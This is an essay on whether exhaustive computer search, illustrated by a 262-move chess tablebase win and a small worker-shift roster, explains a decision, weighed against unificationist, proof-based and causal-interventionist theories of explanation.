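# What counts as an explanation when a decision rests on exhaustive computation

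## Decisions made by checking every option

An exhaustive search examines every option, except those it can rule out by a valid argument, and returns the one that scores best. Programs that search this way play some chess endings without error, and they can draw up staff rosters and delivery routes. Sometimes the only true answer to why such a program picked an option is that it compared the options and this one scored best. Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, so that answer is a complete explanation on some accounts and no explanation at all on others. The question also matters to lawmakers and people who audit AI systems, because they ask for the reasons behind decisions that machines make.

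### A win in 262 moves

Computers have worked out the result of every position in the chess ending where White has a king, a rook and a knight against Black's king and two knights. The title of ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) gives the number of positions with White to move, and White can force a win in 70.08% of them. In one position (counting mirror images as the same position), White needs 262 moves to checkmate against the best defence, the longest win known for any six-piece ending. The only winning first move there is 1.Ke6, which moves the white king to e6. Any other move lets Black draw.

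The position offers a human player few clues. The two sides' pieces are not in contact, and neither side threatens anything. Yet for eleven of White's first fourteen moves, any alternative immediately gives up the win, and from move 125 to move 134 White has to find ten accurate moves in a row. Only one Black reply to 1.Ke6 lasts the full length of the game, and every other reply shortens it by at least 143 moves. If the black king starts one square over, on a1 instead of b1, mate takes 121 moves, and if it starts on a2, b2 or c1, the game is a draw. For dozens of moves at a time, White seems to make no progress, or confines the black knights and then releases them.

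Helmut Conrady, a German computer-chess journalist who studied the position, wrote that "only the chess god Caissa knows why" White must play this exact move. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, after playing through the whole line, remarked that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. (Some simpler endings have been kinder to the people who study them.)

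### Working backwards from checkmate

The 262 moves come from an endgame tablebase, a database giving the result and best move for every chess position with a given small set of pieces. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built an early one for king and queen against king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recounts the method as Thompson explained it in a parked car in New Jersey:

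1. Generate every legal position with the given pieces. For queen against rook there are about 1.9 million.
2. Find the positions that are already checkmate and mark them 0.
3. Take back one move from each position marked 0. The positions this reaches get the mark 1, because the side to move can give mate at once.
4. Take back one move from each position marked 1, and keep only those positions in which *every* legal move leads to a position marked 1. They get the mark 2: whatever the side to move does, mate follows.
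5. Carry on in the same way, one half-move further from mate each time (a half-move is a move by one side), until no position gets a new mark.

Steps 3 and 4 are asymmetric because a player wins if any move reaches a position that is lost for the opponent, but loses only if every move reaches a position that is won for the opponent. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) states the winning condition as a rule about sets. The positions won within *i* + 1 half-moves are those from which some move reaches a position lost within *i*, together with any in which the player to move has already won. Chess has no positions of the second kind, since the player to move at checkmate has lost.

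The second half takes more bookkeeping. In *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014), which applies the method to an old board game, the program keeps a count for each position of the moves whose outcome is still unknown. The count drops by one each time one of those moves is found to give the opponent a win, and if it reaches zero, the position is lost.

Thompson's mainframe took half a day to solve the queen against rook ending. It assigned more than 1.7 million positions a number of half-moves between 0 and 61, where 61 half-moves is a win in 31 moves. Most of the positions left without a number are draws. Captures lead out of the table into a smaller ending, so the builder must solve the smaller endings first.

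Once the table is finished, the program chooses a move by looking up the positions its legal moves lead to. In Thompson's numbering, the 262-move position is marked 523. The position after 1.Ke6 is marked 522, and White's other legal moves all lead to draws, so the program plays 1.Ke6. It doesn't analyze the position during the game, because the builders did all the searching when they made the table.

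The underlying principle is minimax, the standard rule for choosing a move when an opponent will answer it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes its essence as looking ahead as far as possible, trying all moves, and then choosing the best. Suppose White can either push a pawn or wait, Black has two replies to each, and the game then stops with a score, where a high score is good for White. The replies to the push lead to scores of 9 and 2, and the replies to the waiting move lead to 5 and 4. Black will pick the lower score each time, so White cannot get the 9. Pushing is therefore worth 2 and waiting is worth 4, so White waits.

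With a third level, White moves once more before the game stops. The 9 might be the better of two final scores, 9 and 3, the 2 might be the better of 2 and 1, and so on across the tree. The program starts at the bottom and works up to the move it has to make, taking the maximum wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is.

Minimax does not always need to visit every branch. Suppose the program has already found that waiting is worth 4, and then finds the reply that holds the push to 2. It can skip Black's other reply to the push, because no score there could raise the push above 2. This is called pruning. It doesn't change the result, and the search is still exhaustive because a valid argument covers what the program skipped. Minimax becomes Thompson's marking procedure if win, draw and loss replace the scores and the procedure begins at the end of the game instead of the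 current move.

Minimax cannot supply the objective, the quantity a search is set to make as large or as small as possible. The 262-move ending shows this. Lewis Stiller analysed it in 1991 by depth to conversion, which, as ChessBase (2022) explains, restarts the count whenever a capture or promotion changes the material on the board. By that measure the position takes 243 moves. Thompson and Peter Karrer later computed the distance to mate and got 262. Both solutions begin with 1.Ke6, and each is optimal by its own measure, but on move 243 of Stiller's line White captures a knight where a rook check would have forced mate one move sooner.

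Neither measure accounts for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. ChessBase counts five occasions on which White exceeds this limit, so in a tournament the "win" could well be a draw. The "best" move is therefore always best by some objective that a person chose.

### Three workers and three shifts

Chess positions are hard to take in at a glance, so here is a second example that is small enough to check by hand. An employer has three workers, A, B and C, and must assign one to each of three shifts. The table shows the cost to the employer of putting each worker on each shift, in arbitrary units.

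| Worker | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The objective is to minimize total cost. There are three choices for shift 1, two remaining for shift 2 and one for shift 3, which makes six possible assignments.

| A | B | C | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | 4 + 8 + 6 = 18 |
| Shift 1 | Shift 3 | Shift 2 | 4 + 9 + 7 = 20 |
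| **Shift 2** | **Shift 1** | **Shift 3** | **6 + 3 + 6 = 15** |
| Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 1 | 6 + 9 + 5 = 20 |
| Shift 3 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | 9 + 3 + 7 = 19 |
| Shift 3 | Shift 2 | Shift 1 | 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 |

The cheapest of the six combinations costs 15 and puts A on shift 2. A may well object, because shift 1 is where A costs least (4, compared with 6 on shift 2), so moving A seems an odd way to save money. The manager replies that the computer tried all six combinations and this was the cheapest. That is true, and anyone can check it by hand, but the manager hasn't explained which changes to the costs would have put A on a different shift.

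### What A is asking

When A asks "Why am I on shift 2?", A may be asking why the system chose this assignment or why this assignment is the best one. The first is the choice question, which concerns an event in a machine. The answer is that a program computed six totals, compared them and returned the lowest. The second is the merit question, which concerns the assignments themselves. A good answer would explain the costs and how they combine. It would not need to mention a computer, because the assignment already had the lowest total cost before the program ran.

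An answer to the choice question need not answer the merit question. If a second program picked one of the six assignments at random and happened to pick the one that costs 15, the answer to the choice question would be "luck", but the answer to the merit question would not change. If a faulty program returned the second-cheapest assignment, which costs 18, a programmer could answer the choice question fully and accurately by pointing to the faulty line of code. The merit question would have no answer, because that assignment isn't the best.

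Conrady's remark about Caissa makes sense only given this distinction. It was clear why the database gave 1.Ke6, since the position after that move was marked as won and the positions after the other moves were draws. Conrady could not see what about the kings, knights and squares made 1.Ke6 win when the other moves didn't.

The table of six totals shows that 15 is the lowest total. It is less clear whether the table also shows why, and so whether it settles the merit question for A as well. An explanation differs from a justification, which gives grounds for believing that a decision is correct, whether or not those grounds show why it is correct. If a friend with access to a tablebase says that 1.Ke6 wins, the listener has a good justification for playing it but no idea what the move is for. The people who build tablebases have a better justification, because they run a separate check that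 compares each entry with the entries one move further on, and they correct the table wherever two entries are inconsistent.

A plausible explanation can also come with little justification. A chess coach might say that the white king has to head for the centre to keep the black knights apart, and a student might find this satisfying. But it is a weak reason for playing 1.Ke6, because it doesn't show that this king move wins while every other move only draws. In the 262-move ending, the justification is about as strong as it can be, but nobody has much of an explanation. In ordinary life people more often have plausible explanations with little justification, which may be part of why the tablebase seems so strange.

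For A, the list of six totals is a complete and fairly short justification, although a shorter proof that 15 is the minimum exists. If A still feels that something is missing after checking the sums, it must be something other than a reason to believe the result.

### When "we checked everything" is true

Many systems that choose among options have not checked them all, because the number of options grows too fast. Ten workers and ten shifts allow 3,628,800 assignments, and twenty of each allow more than two quintillion. For an assignment problem with no other constraints, mathematicians have methods that find the best answer without listing every case. These methods count as exhaustive because a valid argument rules out the cases they skip. Real rosters must also respect rest periods, qualifications and holidays, and a manager may have to stop the program before it finishes.

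Chess also has too many positions to check them all. *Op1*, the announcement of a partial eight-piece tablebase on the free chess site Lichess, gives the number of legal eight-piece positions as about 3.8 × 10^16, almost a hundred times the number with seven. The partial table holds 1.3% of them and takes up 63 tebibytes, and full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". A game starts with 32 pieces, and Thompson told Friedel that just storing the solution to the whole game would mean dismantling a planetary system.

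Chess programs mostly use partial search, which examines some options and estimates the rest, so the move it chooses may not be the best. Plaat describes the classic design as a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that gives each position a numeric score. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation (2017)* describes how Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used minimax with pruning to cover the possible positions for a fixed number of moves ahead. The explanation "we looked at everything" would have been true only up to that depth, because beyond it Deep Blue relied on its scores.

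*A Computer Composes A Fabled Problem (2017)* shows how far an engine's score can mislead. It discusses a position with four knights against a queen that Stockfish 8, a very strong engine at the time, would score as a draw. The seven-piece tablebase gives a forced mate in 89 moves. Newer engines are stronger, but their scores are still estimates.

Other partial searches leave options out from the start. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples lines of play at random and skips some moves by design. Plaat recalls that this shocked researchers who were used to minimax, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search still worked much better than minimax in the board game Go.

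In the shift problem, suppose the program goes down the list of six assignments in order and the manager stops it after two. It returns the first, at 18, which gives A shift 1. The manager can truthfully say only that this is the better of the two assignments the program tried, since the next one on the list was better still. If the manager tells the staff that the computer found the best roster, the manager is wrong, and the staff can't detect the mistake from the roster alone.

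A trained neural network can also choose a move without search. In a single pass, its layers transform the position into a probability for each possible move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model (2024)* describes work by Ruoss and colleagues in which such a network learned to approximate a strong search-based engine and reached grandmaster strength. The network learned from evaluations that the engine had produced by searching, but it does not repeat that search when it chooses a move.

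*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at grandmaster level without search. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture that does not end the game and 26.1% for a different queen capture. The researchers traced the low probability of the mating move to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around one of the pawns. Checking every legal move for mate would have found the queen capture on h7.

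This network gave every legal move a number without following any of them to see what happened next. It could be said to have "considered every move", but it had not done what makes "we checked everything" convincing. Systems also mix the methods. Deep Blue combined a partial search with a database of all five-piece endings, so the claim that it had checked everything could have been false for one move and true for a later one in the same game. The claim is literally true only when the search is exhaustive, and then only for the options and the objective that someone gave it.

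### Four answers

Suppose the search was exhaustive and the machine worked properly. There are four views on whether "it came out best" explains the decision. On the first, it doesn't, because explaining something means bringing many separate facts under a few general principles, and a list of totals or a table of billions of chess positions leaves the facts separate. On the second, explaining a decision means saying what caused it, and the comparison caused the choice, so reporting the comparison explains it. On the third, what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A wants to know why shift 2 was chosen over shift 1, an accountant wants to know why the total can't go below 15, and an answer that satisfies the accountant may be useless to A. On the fourth, nothing is missing once someone has checked the result. A certificate, a record that lets a checker confirm a result without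 repeating the search that found it, gives people everything they can reasonably demand, and anyone who wants a further "why" is looking for comfort.

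## The view that an explanation must unify

Newton's laws cover both falling objects and orbiting planets, which earlier scientists had treated as separate subjects. On the unificationist view, the laws are explanatory because people can use them to derive many apparently unrelated facts from a few principles. It is hard to say whether an exhaustive search fails to explain on this view, and if so why, although it seems to do the opposite of unifying, since it produces a long list of results, one for each option.

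In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that a theory of explanation has to say how explanations give people understanding. Good grounds for believing something are not enough, since a falling barometer gives people reason to expect a storm but doesn't help them understand why it came. Familiarity isn't enough either, because most people are familiar with refrigerators and few understand them. Friedman's example of a good explanation is that heated water turns to steam because its molecules move faster until they overcome the forces between them and fly apart.

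The same account of molecules also covers the behaviour of gases under pressure, so it replaces several separate assumptions with one. Salmon (1990) states Friedman's thesis as the claim that understanding grows as people reduce the number of independently acceptable assumptions (roughly, assumptions that each need their own evidence). Friedman thought the behaviour of the molecules could explain other things even if it was itself a brute fact, one with no further explanation.

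Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's way of counting assumptions, and in 1981 he proposed counting patterns of reasoning instead. He set out the theory more fully in 1989. He starts from sentences such as "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia". (An allele is a variant of a gene, and an organism with two copies of an allele is homozygous for it.) Replacing some of the words with letters gives a *schematic sentence*, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". *Filling instructions* state what may replace the letters, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. A *schematic argument* is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a *classification* states which of them are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules. Together these make up an argument pattern.

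Some patterns are harder to fit than others, and Kitcher calls the harder ones more *stringent*. The restrictions on a pattern can range from none, so that any argument fits it, to so tight that only one does. Kitcher then considers everything that scientists accept at a given time, and all the ways of deriving some of it from the rest. The *explanatory store* is the set of derivations that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. An argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the store. Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh more conclusions against fewer or more stringent patterns, but he expects that real cases will seldom require it.

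In a stock example, a magician casts a spell on table salt and drops it into water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, but the hex doesn't explain why. According to Kitcher, this is because chemists already have a pattern that starts from molecular structure and covers all salt, hexed or not. The hexing pattern would cover fewer cases by itself, and adding it to the chemical one would increase the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions.

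### Search as a pattern

The procedure that builds a chess tablebase fits Kitcher's format well. Its rule for won positions becomes the pattern "A legal move leads from P to Q, and Q is lost for the side to move there. So P is won", where P and Q stand for legal positions with the given pieces. The rules for checkmates, other lost positions and draws each supply one more pattern.

These four patterns yield the verdict on every position in every tablebase, including all 17.8 billion with White to move in the ending that contains the 262-move win. The premises all come from the rules of chess. The derivations therefore score very high on both Friedman's measure, the number of facts relative to the number of assumptions, and Kitcher's, the number of conclusions relative to the number of patterns. It would be hard to find a scientific theory with a better ratio.

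Kitcher's stringency requirement, which prevents a loose collection of arguments from passing as a single pattern, would not seem to exclude the search patterns. Their vocabulary is fixed, only legal positions may replace the letters, and every step is explicit. Kitcher considers a pattern less stringent if it leaves a step to an unspecified principle. A chess coach's rule that the better-placed king wins would be much less stringent, because "better-placed" could describe a king on almost any square.

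A more promising objection relies on Kitcher's requirement that a derivation have the same number of lines as its pattern. The full derivation of a 262-move win has a line for every position it passes through, so it has far more lines than the full derivation of a mate in two. If the two can't share a pattern, search needs a new pattern for almost every position and unifies nothing.

But Kitcher's own examples are not that strict. His pattern for Mendel's genetics has one line for the expected offspring of a cross, with a note to repeat it for every pair that bred, so it fits family trees of any size. His pattern for traits that related species inherit from a common ancestor repeats a single step along a lineage of any length. If a family tree with a thousand crosses can fit the same pattern as one with two, a long win at chess can fit the same pattern as a short one.

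Minimax is a rather good unifying pattern by Kitcher's criteria, but those criteria ignore the length of each derivation. The derivation of a 262-move win has the same standing as the derivation of a mate in one, because both use the same patterns. A beginner who works through the mate in one can see why the king has no escape, but even a grandmaster who works through the 262-move win gains no comparable understanding. Friedman cared about unification because it was supposed to produce understanding.

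### The bridges of Königsberg

The problem is easier to see in a case where people have both an exhaustive search and a better explanation. In the eighteenth century, a river divided the city of Königsberg (now Kaliningrad) into four areas joined by seven bridges. The puzzle was whether someone could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once.

An exhaustive search checks all 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders in which to cross the seven bridges. An order works only if each bridge starts in the area where the previous one ended. Every order fails, so no walk crosses each bridge exactly once.

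In the 1736 paper that solved the problem, Leonhard Euler accepted that listing all possible routes would settle it, but he rejected the method because it was laborious, would be hopeless with many more bridges, and would turn up a great deal that was irrelevant. Instead, he counted the bridges to each area. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so at most two areas can have an odd number. In Königsberg, the island had five bridges and the other three areas had three each. All four numbers are odd, so the walk is impossible.

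Euler's argument also shows that one more bridge between any two of the areas would have made the walk possible, because both would then have had an even number of bridges, leaving only two areas with an odd number. The list of 5,040 failures doesn't show this. Someone relying on search would have to start again with the 40,320 orders of eight bridges.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) gives the bridges as an example of an explanation that cites the abstract structure of a network and no causes. Unificationists would presumably like to say that Euler's argument explains why the walk is impossible and that the list doesn't. Kitcher makes this kind of judgment about a party trick in which someone appears to knot a telephone cord around a pair of scissors. The scissors come free easily, but only if one starts with a twist that isn't obvious, and people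 who miss it can struggle for hours. Kitcher thinks a description of every tangle they get into would omit the main point, that the layout of the cord makes any attempt without the twist fail.

His formal criteria may not support this judgment in the bridge case. "List every order and check each one" is also a single pattern, and given enough time it produces the right answer for any network of bridges, just as Euler's method does.

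The best repair comes from Kitcher's treatment of a harder version of the salt example. All salt is *hexable*, so "hexable salt dissolves in water" covers as many cases as "salt dissolves in water". Kitcher rejects the hexable version on a principle of simplification, under which a derivation should omit any premise or step its conclusion doesn't need. A unificationist could extend this principle so that when two derivations reach the same conclusion from the same premises, only the shorter one belongs in the store. Euler's few lines would then replace the 5,040 checks.

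The extension gives the right result for Königsberg, but it adds derivation length to Kitcher's criteria. It also helps only when someone has a shorter derivation. Nobody has one for the 262-move win, so the tablebase's derivation would stay in the store and count as the explanation of the win.

### Brute force and coincidence

Some philosophers think that a long enough derivation explains nothing, even if there is nothing better. Marc Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, argues for this with an example from a calculator keypad, where the digits 1 to 9 form a square. Reading the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in one direction and then the other gives a six-digit number, such as 123321 or 951159. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37.

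Sixteen divisions prove this, but they only make it look stranger. A better proof uses the fact that the three digits in each line are evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is therefore

100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

which equals 111,111a + 12,210d, or 1,221(91a + 10d). Since 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37, the number is always a multiple of 37.

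The sixteen divisions leave the result looking like a coincidence, but the algebra shows that it isn't one. According to Lange, an explanatory proof traces a striking feature of the result to a similar feature of the problem. Here the striking feature is that all sixteen numbers share a factor, and the algebra derives this from something else they share. Brute force usually can't do this because it "is not selective", in Lange's words, and uses every detail of the problem.

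Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof when nothing about the result is striking. His example is an integral that happens to equal 4. Other results are striking and still have no explanation. The number e begins 2.718281828, with the digits 1828 appearing twice in a row. Calculating e confirms the repetition but gives no reason for it, and mathematicians regard it as a coincidence.

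Lange argues that Kitcher's theory is wrong about brute-force methods. They apply to a very wide range of problems, so under the theory they probably belong in the explanatory store. Yet a student can prove many geometry theorems by converting the figures to coordinates and working through the algebra, often without learning which feature of the figure mattered. Lange also points out that people can judge whether a proof explains by reading it, without surveying everything else its method could prove.

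The evidence from mathematical practice is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hafner and Mancosu tested Kitcher's model on three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields, number systems that resemble the real numbers. The model's results conflicted with the judgments of mathematicians. One of those mathematicians, Gregory Brumfiel, refused to use a powerful method that proves a statement for the real numbers and then transfers it to all other real closed fields, because he thought it proved results without explaining them. Frans, however, found many examples, including Pythagoras' theorem, in which proofs seem to add to understanding by unifying. These findings are compatible if unification often helps but an all-purpose method can unify without explaining much.

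Lange allows brute force to explain a result only when the striking thing about the result is that it holds in every case. This suggests that the minimax search behind a tablebase explains a general fact about chess endings but not the verdict on any one position. Working back from checkmate unifies the positions in an ending by treating them all alike, so it is a good explanation of why every position has a definite result, however chaotic it looks. But if someone asks why a particular king move wins, the striking thing is that this move succeeds where the others fail, and the search does not trace the difference to anything about the kings, knights and squares.

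Some of those verdicts may have no explanation. Alan Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, calls a general mathematical truth accidental if it has no unified proof, that is, if every proof of it splits into many separate cases. He doesn't mean that it could have been false. A truth can be more or less accidental, since a proof can split into more or fewer cases.

One of Baker's examples is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof used a computer to check 1,476 configurations one at a time, and Baker thinks the theorem is probably an accident. He says Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) could be one too, even if someone proved it, because the best proof might cover all the numbers above some very large one and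 leave a computer to check the rest individually.

Baker denies that the axioms explain a result just because it can be proved from them. The Big Bang is among the causes of everything, but if someone prays for rain and it rains the next day, nobody would say that the Big Bang explains the coincidence, because the connection is too long and roundabout. The same reasoning counts against the claim that the rules of chess explain the 262-move win. For Baker, accidents are brute facts but not fundamental ones, because they lie where a chain of explanation ends.

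On this view, the winning move may win for no reason beyond the variations themselves. Baker's argument supports only "may", because he accepts that people can seldom rule out an undiscovered unified proof. He describes how the number 196,884 turned up in two apparently unrelated branches of mathematics. Many mathematicians at first put it down to coincidence, but they soon found that a whole series of related numbers matched as well, and began to look for a connection. Richard Borcherds eventually found one and won a Fields Medal for the work. Failing to find a reason is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

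The disagreement with Kitcher is about whether a long search explains a result when it is the only proof available. By his criteria it does, because it belongs to the best system anyone has. Lange and Baker would say that the result has been proved but not yet explained. Their answer fits better with Friedman's original demand that an explanation produce understanding, which a proof does not do if it leaves every reader as puzzled as before.

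### Reasoning in the wrong direction

Unificationists must also account for the fact that some explanations work in only one direction. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate either from the other. Kitcher tries to account for this without appealing to causes. People already explain the sizes of objects by describing how they originated and what has happened to them since. A pattern of explanation that started from shadows would cover fewer objects, because unlit objects have no shadows, and adding it to the existing pattern would yield no new conclusions.

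The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a case from Barnes (1992) where this kind of answer seems to fail. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' future positions from their present positions and velocities, or their present positions from their future positions and velocities. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of information and cover the same number of cases, so they are equally unified. Yet people ordinarily think that the present explains the future, and not the other way round. A unificationist could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction in time, but Kitcher can't, because he wants to derive ordinary judgments about causes from facts about unification.

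Kitcher's theory copes fairly well with chess. If a position is won and every move but one only draws, we can infer that the remaining move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. This inference reverses the explanation, because the first position is won on account of where the move leads. But such backward reasoning doesn't reach every position. For instance, it can't establish that a position is won if the position could have arisen only when the opponent blundered from a draw. On Kitcher's theory, the ordinary search patterns therefore explain better, just as an object's history explains its size better than its shadow does.

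The roster is more like Barnes's planets. The lowest total is 6 + 3 + 6 = 15, and any of those four numbers can be worked out from the other three by equally simple arithmetic. The same is true of every roster. But the total of 15 is not the reason A's cost on shift 2 is 6. The manager knows this because the costs were given first and the total was calculated from them. Counting patterns doesn't show that the total depends on the costs and not the reverse.

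### A rule for every roster

A manager who holds this view might tell A that the program always picks the roster with the lowest total cost. This rule and the costs together determine every worker's place on every roster. The answer has some value for A, because it shows that the same rule put A on shift 2, B on shift 1 and C on shift 3, and that nobody singled A out. But the manager could give the same answer to any worker about any shift, and A would learn nothing about this roster from it.

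The manager could give a better explanation by using a principle about the costs. All three workers cost least on shift 1, but only one of them can have it. Moving B to another shift would add at least 5 to the total. Moving A to shift 2 and C to shift 3 adds only 3 (2 for A and 1 for C), while sending A to shift 3 and C to shift 2 would add 7. So B stays on shift 1, A moves to shift 2 and C moves to shift 3. Economists use closely related reasoning, called comparative advantage, to explain why a country may import goods that it could make more cheaply itself. The explanation therefore connects A's shift with facts well outside the roster, as Friedman and Kitcher wanted explanations to do.

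Oddly, Kitcher's criteria count against this better answer. A short comparison of extra costs is enough to find the cheapest roster for three workers, but with twenty workers the cheapest arrangement may depend on long chains of swaps, which the comparison will often fail to resolve. Checking every total works for a roster of any size, given enough time. Since the search pattern already yields all the conclusions, the comparison would be an extra pattern that adds none. Lange objects to this feature because a new method of proof can explain a theorem even if it proves nothing new. A already knew from the six totals that 15 was the lowest. The manager's comparison adds that B would have cost more to move, and a theory of explanation ought to give some credit for that.

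## The view that the computation is the cause and therefore the explanation

People who think that explaining an event means giving its causes can easily solve the flagpole problem. For them, the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse, because the pole blocks the light and the shadow has no effect on the pole. They can explain the roster just as easily, because the program's comparison of the totals caused A to be put on shift 2.

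A manager who tells A about the comparison has therefore explained the choice. This claim is more secure here than for most decisions, because the program uses only the costs and its instructions, and anyone who doubts the account can run it again. If the manager had drawn up the roster by hand, tiredness or a liking for B might have influenced the choice, and nobody could have detected it afterwards.

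### Following the process

The philosopher Wesley Salmon developed a theory of this kind, the causal-mechanical account, in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its two main ideas. A *causal process* is a physical process that can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A shadow can't do this, because a change to its shape disappears as soon as people stop interfering with it. A *causal interaction* is a meeting of two processes that changes both, such as a collision that dents two cars. In Salmon's account, explaining an event means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it.

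A search on a computer fits this account well. A change to a signal in the processor carries through to later steps, like the scuff on the baseball, and an engineer with enough time could log every step from the typed costs to the printed roster. That log seems to be all anyone could want as an answer to the choice question.

But the log would not show which steps mattered. Christopher Hitchcock raised this problem for Salmon with the example of a billiard ball. The cue gives the ball momentum and a smear of chalk, and the ball carries both to the next collision. Nothing in Salmon's account shows that the momentum affects where the balls go and the chalk doesn't. Salmon conceded in 1997 that causal processes alone can't settle what is relevant.

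The log of the shift program contains many details that are irrelevant to A's assignment. It records where in memory the program stored each total. It also records that C costs 5 on shift 1, though that cost could be any number from zero upwards without changing A's shift. These entries look no different from the entry for B's cost on shift 2, which matters a great deal.

### Asking what would have changed the outcome

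James Woodward's interventionist account starts from relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the basic test: C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention is an experimental manipulation of C that affects E, if at all, only through C. The chalk fails this test because wiping it off would not change the ball's path. An explanation needs the actual value of C and a generalization that connects C with E. The generalization must also correctly describe how E would have differed if C had taken other values. Woodward calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

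For Woodward, one explanation of an event is deeper than another if people can use it to answer more questions about how the event would have gone under different conditions. Newton's law of gravitation explains a stone's fall more deeply than Galileo's rule for falling bodies, because it also covers how the stone would fall if the Earth had a different mass. Unlike the unificationists, Woodward does not think an explanation gets deeper by covering more kinds of event. Someone who joins Galileo's rule to Boyle's law for gases has a statement about more things, but learns nothing new about the pressure of any gas. Likewise, a manager who pointed out that the same rule settled everyone's shift would not, on Woodward's view, be explaining any one worker's shift more deeply.

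The search itself ought to impress him. The statement "the program returns the cheapest assignment" holds for any costs the manager could type in, whereas Hooke's law, which relates the force of a spring to how far it is stretched, holds only until the spring breaks. With that statement and the nine costs, the manager can work out what the program would have chosen in any other circumstances, and few explanations in biology or economics allow nearly as much. This is the best case for the causal view, but it assumes that somebody works out the answers. A, who hears only that this roster came out cheapest, can't do so without the costs.

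### What would have put A on shift 1

The cheapest roster with A on shift 1 has B on shift 2 and C on shift 3, and it costs 4 + 8 + 6 = 18. The program's choice costs 15, so A gets shift 1 only if changes in the costs close this gap of 3. A change in any one of four costs could close it.

| Cost | Actual value | A is sure of shift 1 if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A on shift 1 | 4 | below 1 |
| A on shift 2 | 6 | above 9 |
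| B on shift 1 | 3 | above 6 |
| B on shift 2 | 8 | below 5 |

For the last row, let *b* be B's cost on shift 2. The roster with A on shift 1 then costs 4 + *b* + 6, or 10 + *b*, which is less than 15 when *b* is below 5. If B takes a training course and *b* drops to 4, the program returns this roster at a total of 14, and A moves to shift 1 although nothing about A has changed. If only A's own data can change, moving A to shift 1 requires A's cost there to fall from 4 to below 1, or A's cost on shift 2 to rise by a lot.

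No change to any one of C's costs would give A shift 1. Raising C's cost on shift 3 above 10 would make things worse, because the cheapest roster would then put A on shift 3.

When options compete, the deciding fact may be in other people's data. If the manager mentioned only A's costs, the explanation would be true, but A would probably conclude that A was the problem. Much of the writing on explaining automated decisions is based on models that score each loan applicant separately, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

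### Causes and mathematical facts

All this concerns the choice question. The merit question is why this roster is the cheapest, and the computation did not make 6 + 3 + 6 less than 4 + 8 + 6. Woodward accepts that some explanations are not causal for this sort of reason. People can intervene on the layout of Königsberg by building or demolishing bridges, but the connection between the layout and the possibility of the walk is mathematical. Likewise, a training course can change B's cost, but only arithmetic connects that cost with which roster is cheapest.

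Michael Strevens prefers a causal account of such cases, arguing that the mathematics of the bridges represents limits on the causal processes that could move a walker around the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is harder to say about the fact that 23 strawberries won't divide equally among three children. The case of the cheapest roster seems closer to the strawberry example than to the bridges.

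Other philosophers keep Woodward's what-if questions but drop the requirement that explanations be causal. According to the entry on mathematical explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a mathematical fact F explains another fact G if G would have been false had F been false, but not the other way round. The difficulty is that mathematical facts could not have been false, and on David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true.

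Baron, Colyvan and Ripley therefore bring in impossible worlds. Some cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years, and one proposed reason is that a prime number of years helps them avoid predators. They argue that if 13 had not been prime, it would have had other factors and the cicadas would not have evolved that cycle. Alexander Reutlinger instead varies ordinary facts, such as how many bridges there are, and uses the mathematics to work out the result. Victor Gijsbers proposes "quasi-interventions" on mathematical facts, and uses mathematicians' practice to determine which fact explains which.

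Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone can meaningfully vary a mathematical fact, and Marc Lange objects that too many statements about impossible worlds would count as true. Both deny that a mathematical explanation is better if it can answer more what-if questions.

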